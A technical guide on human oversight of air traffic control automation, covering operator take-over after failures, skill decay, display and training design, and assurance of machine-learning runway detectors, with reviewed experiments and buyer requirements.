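A tower controller can link the check to an event by looking at the runway before each clearance to land or take off. The airport in the earlier example has 1,000 movements a day, and its system misses about one conflict every 27 years. Checking before every movement means about ten million checks for each missed conflict. At three seconds each, these take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. If one missed conflict in 20 would otherwise end in a collision, preventing a collision takes about a hundred working years. That time is well spent if the collision would be between two full airliners,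 and the controller can also spot other problems during the same checks.

However, no controller will notice the benefit, because one who handles a fifth of the traffic at that airport would have to work there for about 137 years to encounter one conflict that the system missed. Habit and experience will not be enough to keep controllers making such a check, so the procedure has to require it, and they must have time to do it properly.

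## Whether operators can take over when the automation fails

Most clauses on human oversight rely on a person being able to step in when the machine fails. Under the model clause for the runway tool, for example, the tower controller has to find any conflict that the system misses. If the system loses its data, the supervisor has to start a procedure for working without it. In either case, the operator must notice the failure, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out, perhaps with skills they have not used for months because of the automation.

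### The hardest cases and the least practice

Doubts that operators can take over when automation fails go back at least to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are often difficult, and operators can no longer practise on the easier work because it has been automated.

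An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff could not be expected to have those skills. A control tower could lose similar skills when the last controllers who worked without a conflict alert retire.

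Even a skilled operator needs time to build a mental picture of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. During that time they made predictions and decisions that would help them later. An operator who has to act immediately after a failure has had no time to do this.

Monitoring the machine's decisions is also hard. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator can't check its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

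Bainbridge based this argument on other researchers' work and reported no experiment of her own. In some of the studies she cited, automation helped in difficult conditions. Overall control in a complex cockpit simulation was better with an autopilot, and pilots in another study reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. A tool that handles a controller's routine coordination might likewise free attention for an emergency. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly when the tool does the same work that the controller must do after it fails.

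### Losing the picture

Operators who stop taking part in decisions can lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers call the result out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Wickens divides the problem into failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and losing the manual skill to deal with it.

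The lack of understanding comes partly from the generation effect, the tendency to remember an action better after producing it oneself. A controller is more likely to remember a truck after telling it to wait at a crossing than if software sent the instruction, which the controller may have seen on the screen and forgotten. Wickens also blames automation that does not show what it is doing and why.

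Operators tend to respond worst to the first failure, because they don't expect it. An experiment that averages over many failures can therefore overstate how well they would take over in a control tower.

Wickens describes a University of Michigan experiment that used a simulated robotic arm to test how people handle the first failure of automation. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and others let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, the line on the seventh trial led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot had given the best routine performance, but the people using it did worst when the guidance was wrong. Those who steered along the line themselves gained some of the benefit in routine trials, and their performance suffered little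 when the guidance failed.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

According to the lumberjack effect hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Much of the decline is supposed to come from operators losing situation awareness.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment varied a task's degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title). The meta-analysts ranked the degrees within each experiment, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. They used ranks because few of the original papers had reported effect sizes.

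Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. If there are no ties, a value of −0.34 means that the higher degree of automation gave the lower result in about two-thirds of comparisons between two degrees.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 |
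| Performance on that task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation's benefit in routine work is well supported. Its disadvantage after a breakdown is statistically significant but rests on nine experiments, and the workload result just missed significance. The situation awareness result was barely significant, with five experiments finding a loss, four no effect and two an improvement. Some experiments measured awareness by asking people about the current situation, while others counted the failures people missed or the wrong advice they followed, and these errors may have causes other than poor awareness.

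Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer mainly where automation goes beyond analysing information and begins to choose the action. Six experiments compared degrees of automation on either side of that boundary. In these, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. On this evidence, the version of the runway tool that advises a go-around carries more risk than the one that only shows the conflict.

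However, the evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks. Going by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin laboratory ran both. One was the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students had trouble returning to manual work only if their aid had carried out the actions as well as choosing them. The location of the boundary is therefore a reasonable guess that needs more testing.

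Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. A half-second delay and a one-minute delay count equally if both are statistically significant, so nobody can derive a take-over time from these figures.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and the one with air traffic controllers was coded as showing no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. But in that experiment, by Metzger and Parasuraman, an inaccurate aid made controllers worse at detecting one conflict, so the coding evidently left out part of the result.

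Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures with computer support in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of the prediction. The experiment found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

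Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describe this work alongside other nuclear studies. In one study, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measured effect on awareness, workload or how well participants performed when the automation failed. The slides list several reasons for caution, including that most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics also suggest that only about six people took part, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

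In another study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts searched the recordings for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They flagged 17 probable cases and examined each one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

For a 1998 experiment, specialists classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce this classification from records of what the automatic devices had done, and they could get almost any result depending on the index they used. The "degree of automation" may therefore not be a definite quantity in a complex plant. This matters less for the runway tool, because its three versions are easy to rank.

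Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment did not properly test the lumberjack hypothesis. Their main objection was that the hypothesis is about failures of the aid itself, such as a system that recommends the wrong step or stops working. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid may well help more.

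They also criticised the measure of awareness, which relied on asking crews how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know this from training without knowing whether a particular valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a difference in how they handled failures. It also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern. According to the slides, this result was statistically stronger than the improvement in awareness, which was of borderline significance.

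The objection about the valve is convincing. A runway alert that works while a truck driver ignores a red light resembles the nuclear experiment, which gives no reason to think that more automation would make the controller worse at dealing with the truck. The nuclear crews never faced the equivalent of an alert that fails to detect the truck. But showing that the experiment was a poor test of the hypothesis doesn't supply the missing evidence from experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings. A buyer can use the hypothesis to decide what to test first, but should not put its correlations into a safety calculation.

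### When a simple aid fails

Two more recent experiments used simulated air traffic control and let the aid itself fail. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to keep aircraft apart. For half the students, a simple aid highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close. For the others, an advanced aid found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Over three half-hour sessions, each aid handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six.

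Students with the advanced aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly. That delay may be harmless when aircraft are minutes apart, but an airliner approaching a runway at 140 knots covers about 870 metres in that time. The 12.1-second figure would not apply to a tower, where the task and the staff are different.

Performance also varied with the students' workload, fatigue and trust in the aid, which they rated every three minutes on a scale of 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would then resolve about 70%. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. Greater trust went with better performance, perhaps because students trusted the aid more once they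 had learned when it would fail. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload and a harmful effect of trust, so these relationships are not yet reliable enough to base a staffing rule on.

The other experiment, also published in 2025, tested whether a simple aid can help people catch the failure of an advanced one. It had 192 participants and used similar aids. The simple aid highlighted conflicts and near misses, and the advanced aid resolved conflicts. Participants had one aid or both, and the automation failed only once. The table compares how many participants missed the failure in the other groups with how many missed it in the group that had only the advanced aid.

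| Aids provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced only | Advanced aid | Baseline for comparison |
| Both | Advanced aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both aids | 15 points more |
| Simple only | Simple aid | 42 points more |

When the simple aid kept working, participants also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than the group with only the advanced aid. The highlighting showed them a conflict that the advanced aid had left unresolved. When the highlighting failed too, people seem to have taken its absence to mean that there was nothing to find.

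The result for the simple aid alone matters most for a runway alert, which also works by directing attention. A tool that leaves every decision to the controller can still lead to a missed conflict if the controller has come to look only where it points. A buyer relying on the lumberjack hypothesis would not expect this. Griffiths and colleagues found no such difference in misses, possibly because their aids failed six times and students learned to search for themselves. A runway system that fails once in many years is closer to the experiment with a single failure.

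The table also gives a rough test of when a second aid is worth having. Let *q* be the share of the advanced aid's failures in which the simple aid fails as well. Adding the simple aid reduces misses if

8(1 − *q*) > 15*q*

which is true when *q* is below 8 ÷ 23, or about 35%. Another task would give a different limit, but the calculation shows why the two aids should not depend on the same data. In the advising version of the runway tool, the alert and the proposed go-around both need a track of the truck, so they fail together and *q* is close to 100%. The red lights at LaGuardia, which did not need that track, kept working.

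### Skill decay among controllers

Air traffic controllers had little practice during the pandemic. EASA's *ATM Staff Skills and Knowledge* listed the reasons for concern: fewer shifts and hours in position, unfamiliar traffic patterns, and aircraft with different performance. EASA expected controllers to lose currency, meaning recent practice, and possibly competence if the quiet period lasted. This was a forecast, not a measurement of controllers' performance.

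Controllers have also reported a decline in their own skills. In survey responses about the period, those at large international airports perceived more loss than others. The responses suggested that skills that apply factual knowledge were the most vulnerable, particularly when used in isolation. Respondents rated simulator sessions, checklists and face-to-face briefings highest as remedies. These answers help in choosing which skills to test, but they don't measure how much slower or less accurate controllers became. Staff at the busiest airports may have reported more decline because their traffic differed more from normal.

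Skill decline is harder to establish by measurement. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022), a preliminary study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, gives a practical reason for finding out how and when skills decay. Training can prevent the loss, but it is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. Without a measured rate of decline, an employer has to guess whether controllers need practice every month or every year.

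The pandemic's quiet traffic is also an imperfect guide to the effects of automation, because it gave controllers less of every task. A controller with a conflict alert still talks to crews and clears aircraft all day, and may lose only the habit of searching for conflicts. That loss could go unnoticed because the rest of the controller's work still looks expert.

A buyer can measure the effect locally by testing controllers on the same kind of simulated traffic, without the tool, before they start using it and again after six and twelve months of use. The test also needs a comparison group that still works without the tool, because people improve by repeating a test. Until such results exist, a specification should assume that unused skills decline, but should not assume a particular rate.

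### What a specification may assume

What a buyer can expect of the operator depends on how the automation fails.

| Failure | What the operator has to go on | What the specification may assume |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory tool announces that it has stopped working | An alarm, and traffic that the operator has been controlling | The operator carries on by hand, at a traffic level that staff have practised without the tool |
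| The system misses a conflict | No signal from the system | No take-over unless a routine check reveals the conflict |
| The system gives wrong advice | A plausible proposal | Some operators will follow it; trials must show how many |
| A system that has been instructing aircraft stops | An alarm, and traffic that the operator has only been watching | No immediate take-over; something else keeps aircraft apart while the operator builds a picture |

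Take-over times need a limit that nearly everyone meets, because an average doesn't show how many responses are slow. Reaction times usually have a long tail. If take-over times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about 10% take more than 15 seconds and 5% take more than 18. The model clause allows 15 seconds for the controller and two colleagues together, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a typical response of 8 seconds even though about one in ten would come too late.

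To take over successfully, a controller must also choose the right response and act in time after noticing the failure. In an invented example, 90% of controllers notice a failure, 95% of those choose the right response, and 90% of those act in time, so the overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. A safety case that reported only the share who noticed would overstate the protection. The trials should count each controller's first unexpected failure separately from later ones and include controllers who are busy and near the end of a shift.

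Operators can also take over fully only when traffic is low enough to manage without the automation. If a controller is handling 18 aircraft with automation but can manage only 12 without it, six have to leave first. With no new arrivals and one departure every two minutes, that takes 12 minutes. Either a backup has to keep working for at least that long, or the service has to limit traffic to 12 aircraft from the start and give up the extra capacity.

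Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. The version of the runway tool that transmits a go-around unless the controller cancels it comes close to this case, because a controller who has been talking to another aircraft may have three or four seconds to read the message, check the traffic and cancel. The buyer should therefore not count the cancel button as protection against a wrong go-around, and should approve this version only if an uncancelled wrong go-around would be acceptably safe.

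## Designing displays, tasks and training that keep operators involved

An operator who has only been watching a machine is poorly prepared to take over from it. To prevent this, designers can leave the operator some of the traffic to control, ask the operator questions during quiet periods, put fictional aircraft on the screen, explain the machine's advice, or let trainees see the machine fail. Researchers have tried each of these, but mostly in sessions of a few hours or less.

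### Dividing the traffic between controller and machine

Automation usually takes over one task at a time for all aircraft. For example, software first detects all the conflicts, then also proposes all the solutions, and the controller spends more and more time checking its output. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studied a different division, in which software handles some flights completely and a controller handles the others in the same airspace. The controller still finds conflicts and gives instructions. Because the software takes the simple flights, the controller also gets daily practice with difficult ones. Bainbridge feared that automation would take that practice away.

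EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre (MUAC), which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, plans to work this way. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes ARGOS as the centre's next-generation control system. According to MUAC's *ARGOS* slides, the system would keep aircraft apart by itself in basic situations and support the controller in complex ones. An initial requirement is that the traffic it handles be free of conflicts by 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because predictions are less certain further ahead.

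In the main test, 14 Maastricht controllers with 6 to 33 years' experience each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. Software controlled roughly half the flights, and the controllers could not take any of these back. De Rooij compared two ways of choosing them:

- *By flow.* The software took flights that changed height by less than 5,000 feet, and all those to or from Amsterdam.
- *By interaction.* A simulation predicted which flights would come near each other, and both flights in each such pair went to the same side.

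The software solved conflicts between its own flights. If one of its flights conflicted with a controller's flight, the controller had to solve the conflict, but the software highlighted the pair up to eight minutes ahead.

Nine controllers preferred the division by interaction, two preferred the division by flow, and three had no preference. When interacting flights stayed together, controllers spent less effort checking mixed pairs and more on pairs that were entirely theirs. An alarm for an imminent loss of separation went off eight times, each time for a different controller, and always under the division by flow. This was mainly because the software, which had not been programmed with a local agreement about the height of Amsterdam arrivals, brought them down later than a controller would have. Better programming might therefore have removed much of the difference. The distance flown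 hardly changed. Workload differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the division by flow happened to leave the controller with more flights.

These results support keeping interacting flights together. They do not show that dividing the traffic keeps controllers more alert than supervising all of it, because de Rooij had no group that only supervised. He also assumed that the software would never fail. However, in one unplanned event, an automated flight did not make a climb the software had instructed. Most controllers seemed surprised and could not immediately tell whether the fault lay with the software, the pilot or the simulator.

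Under this arrangement, the controller knows less about the software's half of the traffic. Eye tracking showed that controllers looked mainly at the areas where their own flights were. In an earlier trial with six controllers, one overlooked a conflict between their own flight and an automated one because the automated aircraft came out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). A complete software failure would be harder still to handle. The main test reached 35 flights at once, while Maastricht allows one controller no more than 24 in that airspace, even briefly. If the software had stopped then, the controller would have been 11 flights over the limit and unfamiliar with about half the traffic.

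An airport with one runway cannot easily divide its traffic like this, because every arrival and departure affects the next. It could more plausibly let software handle all movements in an area that no runway traffic crosses, such as a remote apron, and leave the runway and its crossings entirely to controllers. Nobody has tested whether that would keep tower controllers involved. De Rooij also recommends giving controllers a minimum number of flights, because some controllers in the earlier trial handed over nearly everything and risked boredom.

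### Asking questions during quiet periods

A supervisor who has no decisions to make can still be asked questions about the traffic. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tested this kind of prompt in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, using a small window beside a radar screen. Every 100 seconds, the window showed a yes-or-no question and allowed 30 seconds for the answer. The easier questions were about what was on the screen or had just happened, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. The harder ones also covered what would happen next, such as how long a conflict would take to become critical.

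The eight participants were students and staff at TU Delft, and none was a professional controller. Software controlled all the traffic for either 7 or 29 minutes, then an alarm signalled that it had failed and the participant took over. After 29 minutes, participants' workload jumped less if they had been answering the harder questions, but they did not control the traffic measurably better. No aircraft came too close to another under either set of questions.

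All participants answered questions throughout, so the experiment compared harder questions with easier ones and cannot show whether either kind is better than none. Participants also knew that the software might fail, and the alarm alerted them when it had. The questions might help someone respond to a failure after an alarm, but the experiment did not test whether they help anyone notice a failure without one.

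Questions were open for 30 of every 100 seconds, so answering them could take up to 30% of a supervisor's time. Some participants found the questions annoying, especially if they had already seen the software fail and wanted to watch it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for live operations but might work better in training, where it could direct beginners' attention to the right things.

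Questions would be particularly hard to time in a tower. A designer could block them whenever an aircraft was within two minutes of the runway, but an airport with 1,000 movements a day averages one about every 86 seconds. The rule would therefore block questions for nearly the whole day, and the tool would ask them mostly at night.

### Fictional threats and fictional aircraft

Baggage screeners have a problem similar to that of a controller with a reliable alert, because they search all day for something that rarely appears. Threat image projection software makes threats appear more often by adding the image of a weapon or another banned item to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener finds out that a threat is fictional only after reporting it.

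Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and a screener checks 1,000 bags per shift. The screener will see a real weapon about once in 100 shifts. If the software adds an image of a weapon to one bag in 200, the same screener will see five apparent weapons per shift. Finding them regularly gives the screener more reason to keep searching carefully.

*Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger as evidence that threat image projection improves detection when the images are varied, but does not give the size of the improvement. Projection also lets an airport measure screeners' performance. If a screener finds 90 of 100 fictional items, their true detection rate for items of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. That range may not apply to a real threat that looks unlike anything in the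 image library.

Badea (2021), in *Gamification*, points out that screeners have no choice about taking part in projection, that the fictional threats may add stress, and that repeated ones may dull the response to a real threat.

Fictional threats are much less suitable for a runway display than for baggage screening. A bag can wait while the screener learns that the weapon was not real, but a fictional truck on the runway could lead a controller to order a real airliner to go around. The TU Delft researchers therefore gave their fictional aircraft a different colour and shape, and told participants that they were fictional. This made the method safer, but it also removed the uncertainty that makes a baggage screener search every image.

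Sixteen students and staff took part in the experiment, eight in each group. For 67 minutes, they supervised software that controlled about 11 aircraft at a time, and reported anything it did wrong. One group also had to steer about two fictional aircraft safely through the traffic. The software then failed, the fictional aircraft vanished, and everyone controlled the real traffic by hand for 12 minutes.

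Participants with fictional aircraft reported concentrating more. They clicked about as often before the failure as after it, whereas the others became much more active once they had to take over. But the participants with fictional aircraft were not significantly better at supervision or manual control. All 16 participants found all seven of the software's errors, so the fictional aircraft could not have improved detection. The errors came about every ten minutes and were of types the participants already knew, which made the test far easier than watching for failures that happen years apart.

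The fictional aircraft may also have caused harm. Five of the eight people who had them reported errors that had not occurred, compared with one of the other eight. Badea and colleagues suggest that these people may have been more alert to borderline events. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. Some participants found the fictional aircraft distracting. Those who treated them as real took longer than those who gave them low priority to report the one case in which two real aircraft came too close.

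The abstract of Badea's 2021 thesis on the experiment reported better supervisory performance. The 2025 paper found no significant improvement, which is the sounder reading because both groups detected every error. The paper suggests that fictional aircraft may still be useful in quiet periods such as nights, if controllers can switch them off. For tower controllers, fictional aircraft are safer in a simulator, where the instructor does not have to reveal which trucks will cause trouble.

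### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation can help an operator reject wrong advice if it contains something the operator can check. Suppose the runway tool proposes sending an airliner around and gives "high collision risk" as the reason. That reason only restates the conclusion, so it may make the proposal more persuasive without making it easier to check. If the tool instead shows "Truck 1 moving, 60 m from runway 4", the controller can look for the truck. If the truck is parked somewhere else, the proposal is probably wrong.

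The best evidence for this comes from the experiment that Wickens described, in which a display of aircraft heights helped people cope with bad advice from an aid. The display showed the traffic that the proposed manoeuvre would affect, but explained nothing about the aid.

Studies of explanations often measure whether people accept advice, rather than whether they notice when it is wrong. De Rooij cites a 2022 study by Westin and colleagues in which controllers' acceptance depended more on whether a proposal matched their own way of working than on how much the software revealed. Controllers who accept more proposals of every kind will also accept more wrong ones, and an error that looks like the controller's own work may be especially hard to spot. A trial of explanations should therefore include wrong proposals and count how many of these the controllers reject.

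Badea and colleagues say another benefit of transparency is that controllers need to verify the system less often. This saves effort when the system is right, but it could make controllers complacent if the system's errors are rare and serious.

Explanations also take time to read. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds, but the model clause gives the controller only eight seconds to look, decide and respond. De Rooij notes that more information about how a system works can clutter the display, increase workload and delay responses.

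The time available limits how much an AI assistant can explain, as three prototypes in Kirwan's (2025) *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* show. A cockpit assistant suggests up to three alternative airports in under a minute. The same job takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes, so the crew has time to ask why it chose those airports. A tower assistant that sequences arrivals and departures on a single runway gives a one-line explanation, such as that an approaching aircraft is too fast. An assistant for startled pilots directs their eyes to the right instrument, and in simulator trials the pilots had little time for any explanation.

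Some tools show a confidence figure, which should match how often they are right. If a tool shows 90% for 1,000 proposals, about 900 of them should be correct. But an average like this can hide a serious weakness, as in this invented case:

| Conditions | Proposals showing 90% | Correct | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Fog | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

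The 90% figure is exactly right overall, but in fog the tool still shows 90% when it is wrong more often than right. The controller also cannot check by looking out of the window in fog. A buyer should therefore require separate results for each condition in the operational domain. The tool should not show a figure in fog unless that figure is trustworthy.

A confidence figure attached to a proposal doesn't help operators when the tool misses something, because the tool then makes no proposal. The "unable to predict" marker proposed after the LaGuardia collision would help with some misses, since it appears when the software has detected something but cannot track it. Showing operators the data that the software has rejected would also be useful. At LaGuardia, a view of the raw radar echoes might at least have shown the controller that the picture was unreliable.

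When there is more time, the tool could hold back its advice until the operator has decided. De Rooij suggests that the software could then show a controller an alternative only if it was clearly better. For example, if the controller is about to turn an aircraft left, the software might show that turning right gives the same separation with less delay. The controller still has to understand the traffic, because the software shows no answer until they have chosen one. De Rooij did not test this idea, and warns that controllers might come to rely on the software to catch their mistakes. The approach would suit a flow manager with an hour to plan much better than a tower controller with an aircraft on final approach.

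### Practising with a tool that fails

In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the aid fail seemed to protect students better than a warning did. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had tested this idea as training in 2008, with 24 participants in a process-control simulation. Participants who experienced rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only told that failures were possible. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. Both studies measured the effect within a short period, so they do not show how often an airport should repeat the training.

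Controllers need this practice because they will not get it in normal work. At the airport in the earlier example, a controller has about a one-in-five chance of encountering a missed conflict in a 30-year career. Two simulator exercises a year would provide 60 over that time.

The exercises should reproduce failures that give no warning. In one, several trucks could bunch up near a runway until the software loses track of them, and then one could drive onto the runway. In another, the tool could propose a go-around that would send the airliner into a departing aircraft. Instructors should vary the place and time of the failures, or controllers may learn to recognise only those they have practised. Many sessions should also pass with nothing going wrong, so that controllers don't learn to expect trouble only in the simulator.

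Seeing a failure can reduce trust in a system more than its reliability warrants. Kim and colleagues found that participants trusted the automation less when they encountered a failure early on. After controllers see a failure in training, the instructor should explain how common it is in real operation, or they may start to ignore a tool that is usually right.

Teaching operators how a system works is a useful addition to other training but probably can't replace it. De Rooij cites driving experiments by Khastgir and colleagues (2018) in which people who learned about a system and its limits trusted it highly, however capable it was. Safe use requires operators to match their trust to the system's actual reliability. An examiner can test this by giving controllers good and bad advice and seeing whether they treat the two differently.

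### Turning the remedies into requirements

Kirwan offers designers a ready-made list of questions covering 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Of these requirements, 51 are shared with EASA's guidance. Kirwan drew them from a review of human-factors research and four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals, then went through the questions with the teams behind the three prototypes, which usually took a day per team. All three teams found the exercise useful, and it identified 27 points to change or test in the startled-pilot assistant.

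That is good evidence that the list helps designers find things they have overlooked, but not that a system that meets the list is safer, because nobody compared designs made with and without it. The questions can also be answered too easily. One is whether people trust the AI without trusting it too much. In the review, the answer was yes for the prototypes because pilots and controllers knew they were using prototypes, though nobody had taught them to recognise the AI's malfunctions. That answer may no longer hold after two years of reliable service.

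A buyer should therefore turn each question into a measurable requirement. The table does this for an airport, with illustrative values, and gives the basis for each requirement.

| Requirement | Related question in Kirwan's set | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the tool, and regularly afterwards, each controller faces an unannounced miss and unannounced wrong advice in a simulator | Has the user seen incorrect AI advice in simulation training? | Experiments with students; the interval is expert judgement |
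| The controller can see radar echoes and transponder positions that the AI has not filtered | Are there enough non-AI displays to verify the true state of the system? | Expert judgement, supported by the experiment with the height display |
| If software controls some of the traffic, the same side controls both parties to any predicted conflict | How are tasks balanced between human and AI? | Experiment with 14 controllers, for preference and coordination only |
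| The reason for a proposal fits in eight words and names the vehicle and its position | Does the explanation use operational terms? | Expert judgement |
| Any confidence figure matches the measured success rate in each weather and light condition | Can the user see uncertainty estimates on request? | Expert judgement |
| Enough controllers are on duty to handle the traffic if the tool fails | Are there enough skilled staff to recover the situation? | Expert judgement |
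| The system records its data, its alerts and the controller's responses | Are logs available after a failure? | Expert judgement |
| Live tower displays carry no quiz questions or fictional aircraft | None | Expert judgement; two small experiments found no better control of traffic |

Expert judgement is enough to justify keeping logs, because they cost little and investigators need them. It is a weaker reason to add anything to the controller's screen, because each addition can draw attention away from the runway. If the buyer has to choose, failure training and an unfiltered view of the traffic should come before explanations and confidence figures, because the first two have at least some experimental support and can help even when the tool gives no alert.

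## Assuring the machine-learning component

If a contract requires a detection rate, somebody has to show that the system achieves it. Assurance is the planned collection of evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Engineers have established ways of collecting this evidence for ordinary software, but some do not work for a trained model.

A camera-based runway-occupancy detector uses a trained model to mark each aircraft, vehicle and person in video from cameras on a mast. Ordinary software then checks whether any of them is inside the hold lines, and the tower display shows the runway as occupied, clear or unknown. The controller makes every decision, which puts the detector at EASA Level 1A.

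### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

In conventional aviation software, engineers divide a system's requirements into smaller ones and write code for each. A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and test. Code that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for. EASA explains that this approach does not quantify software reliability. Safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random, and rely on a disciplined process to keep programming errors rare.

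This approach works for the detector's occupancy rule but not for its model. The model may consist of 20 million numbers, which training adjusted until the output matched the labels on example pictures. None of these numbers stands for "detect a snowplough", and reading them all would not reveal whether the model can find one against a low sun. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, explain in their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that people cannot directly understand a complex model's design or trace its details to what the system needs to do. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, likewise found in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* that its specifications for small aeroplanes were inadequate for machine learning.

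A trained model also gives some wrong answers when everything is running as designed, so its safety assessment needs measured error rates. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which extends the usual assurance process to cover data, training and the resulting model. The developer has to show that the model meets its requirements and performs well on images it was not trained on. The cameras, the occupancy rule and the display still go through conventional assurance.

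### Learning assurance step by step

The developer first turns the system's operational domain into a more detailed one for the model. The system's domain may simply include "night", but the model's needs ranges for brightness, contrast and the blur that appears when wind shakes the mast. Some ranges depend on others. For example, visibility of 800 metres is enough to find a truck 300 metres from the camera but not one 1,500 metres away. If the model's domain is narrower than the system's, another sensor has to cover the difference or the display has to show "unknown".

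The system must also recognise when conditions are outside the domain. Visibility is easy to check because an instrument can measure it, but an unusual picture is hard to recognise. EASA suggests using a second detector to estimate whether a picture resembles the development data, though this detector also needs testing.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA now describes the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. This makes omissions from the domain serious, because if nobody lists reflections on a wet runway, the model may mistake a reflection for a truck even if every later step succeeds. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticises EASA's framework for giving developers limited guidance on how to define these domains and keep them consistent with the network they build.

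The developer next sets requirements for the pictures' origin, resolution, labels and coverage, then collects pictures to match. One way to check coverage is to divide the domain into cells and count the pictures in each. With four light conditions, five kinds of weather, six types of object and eight parts of the runway, there are 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 = 960 cells. Many will be nearly empty, such as the cell for a person at the far end of the runway in fog at night.

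MLEAP, a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. It found that developers have to assess data completeness case by case, using several methods and usually much expert work. One method plots the pictures as points in two dimensions, where gaps and dense clusters may reveal what is missing. Another measures the complexity of different parts of the data, since a complex part probably needs more examples. Experts can use these methods to find gaps, but not to certify that there are none.

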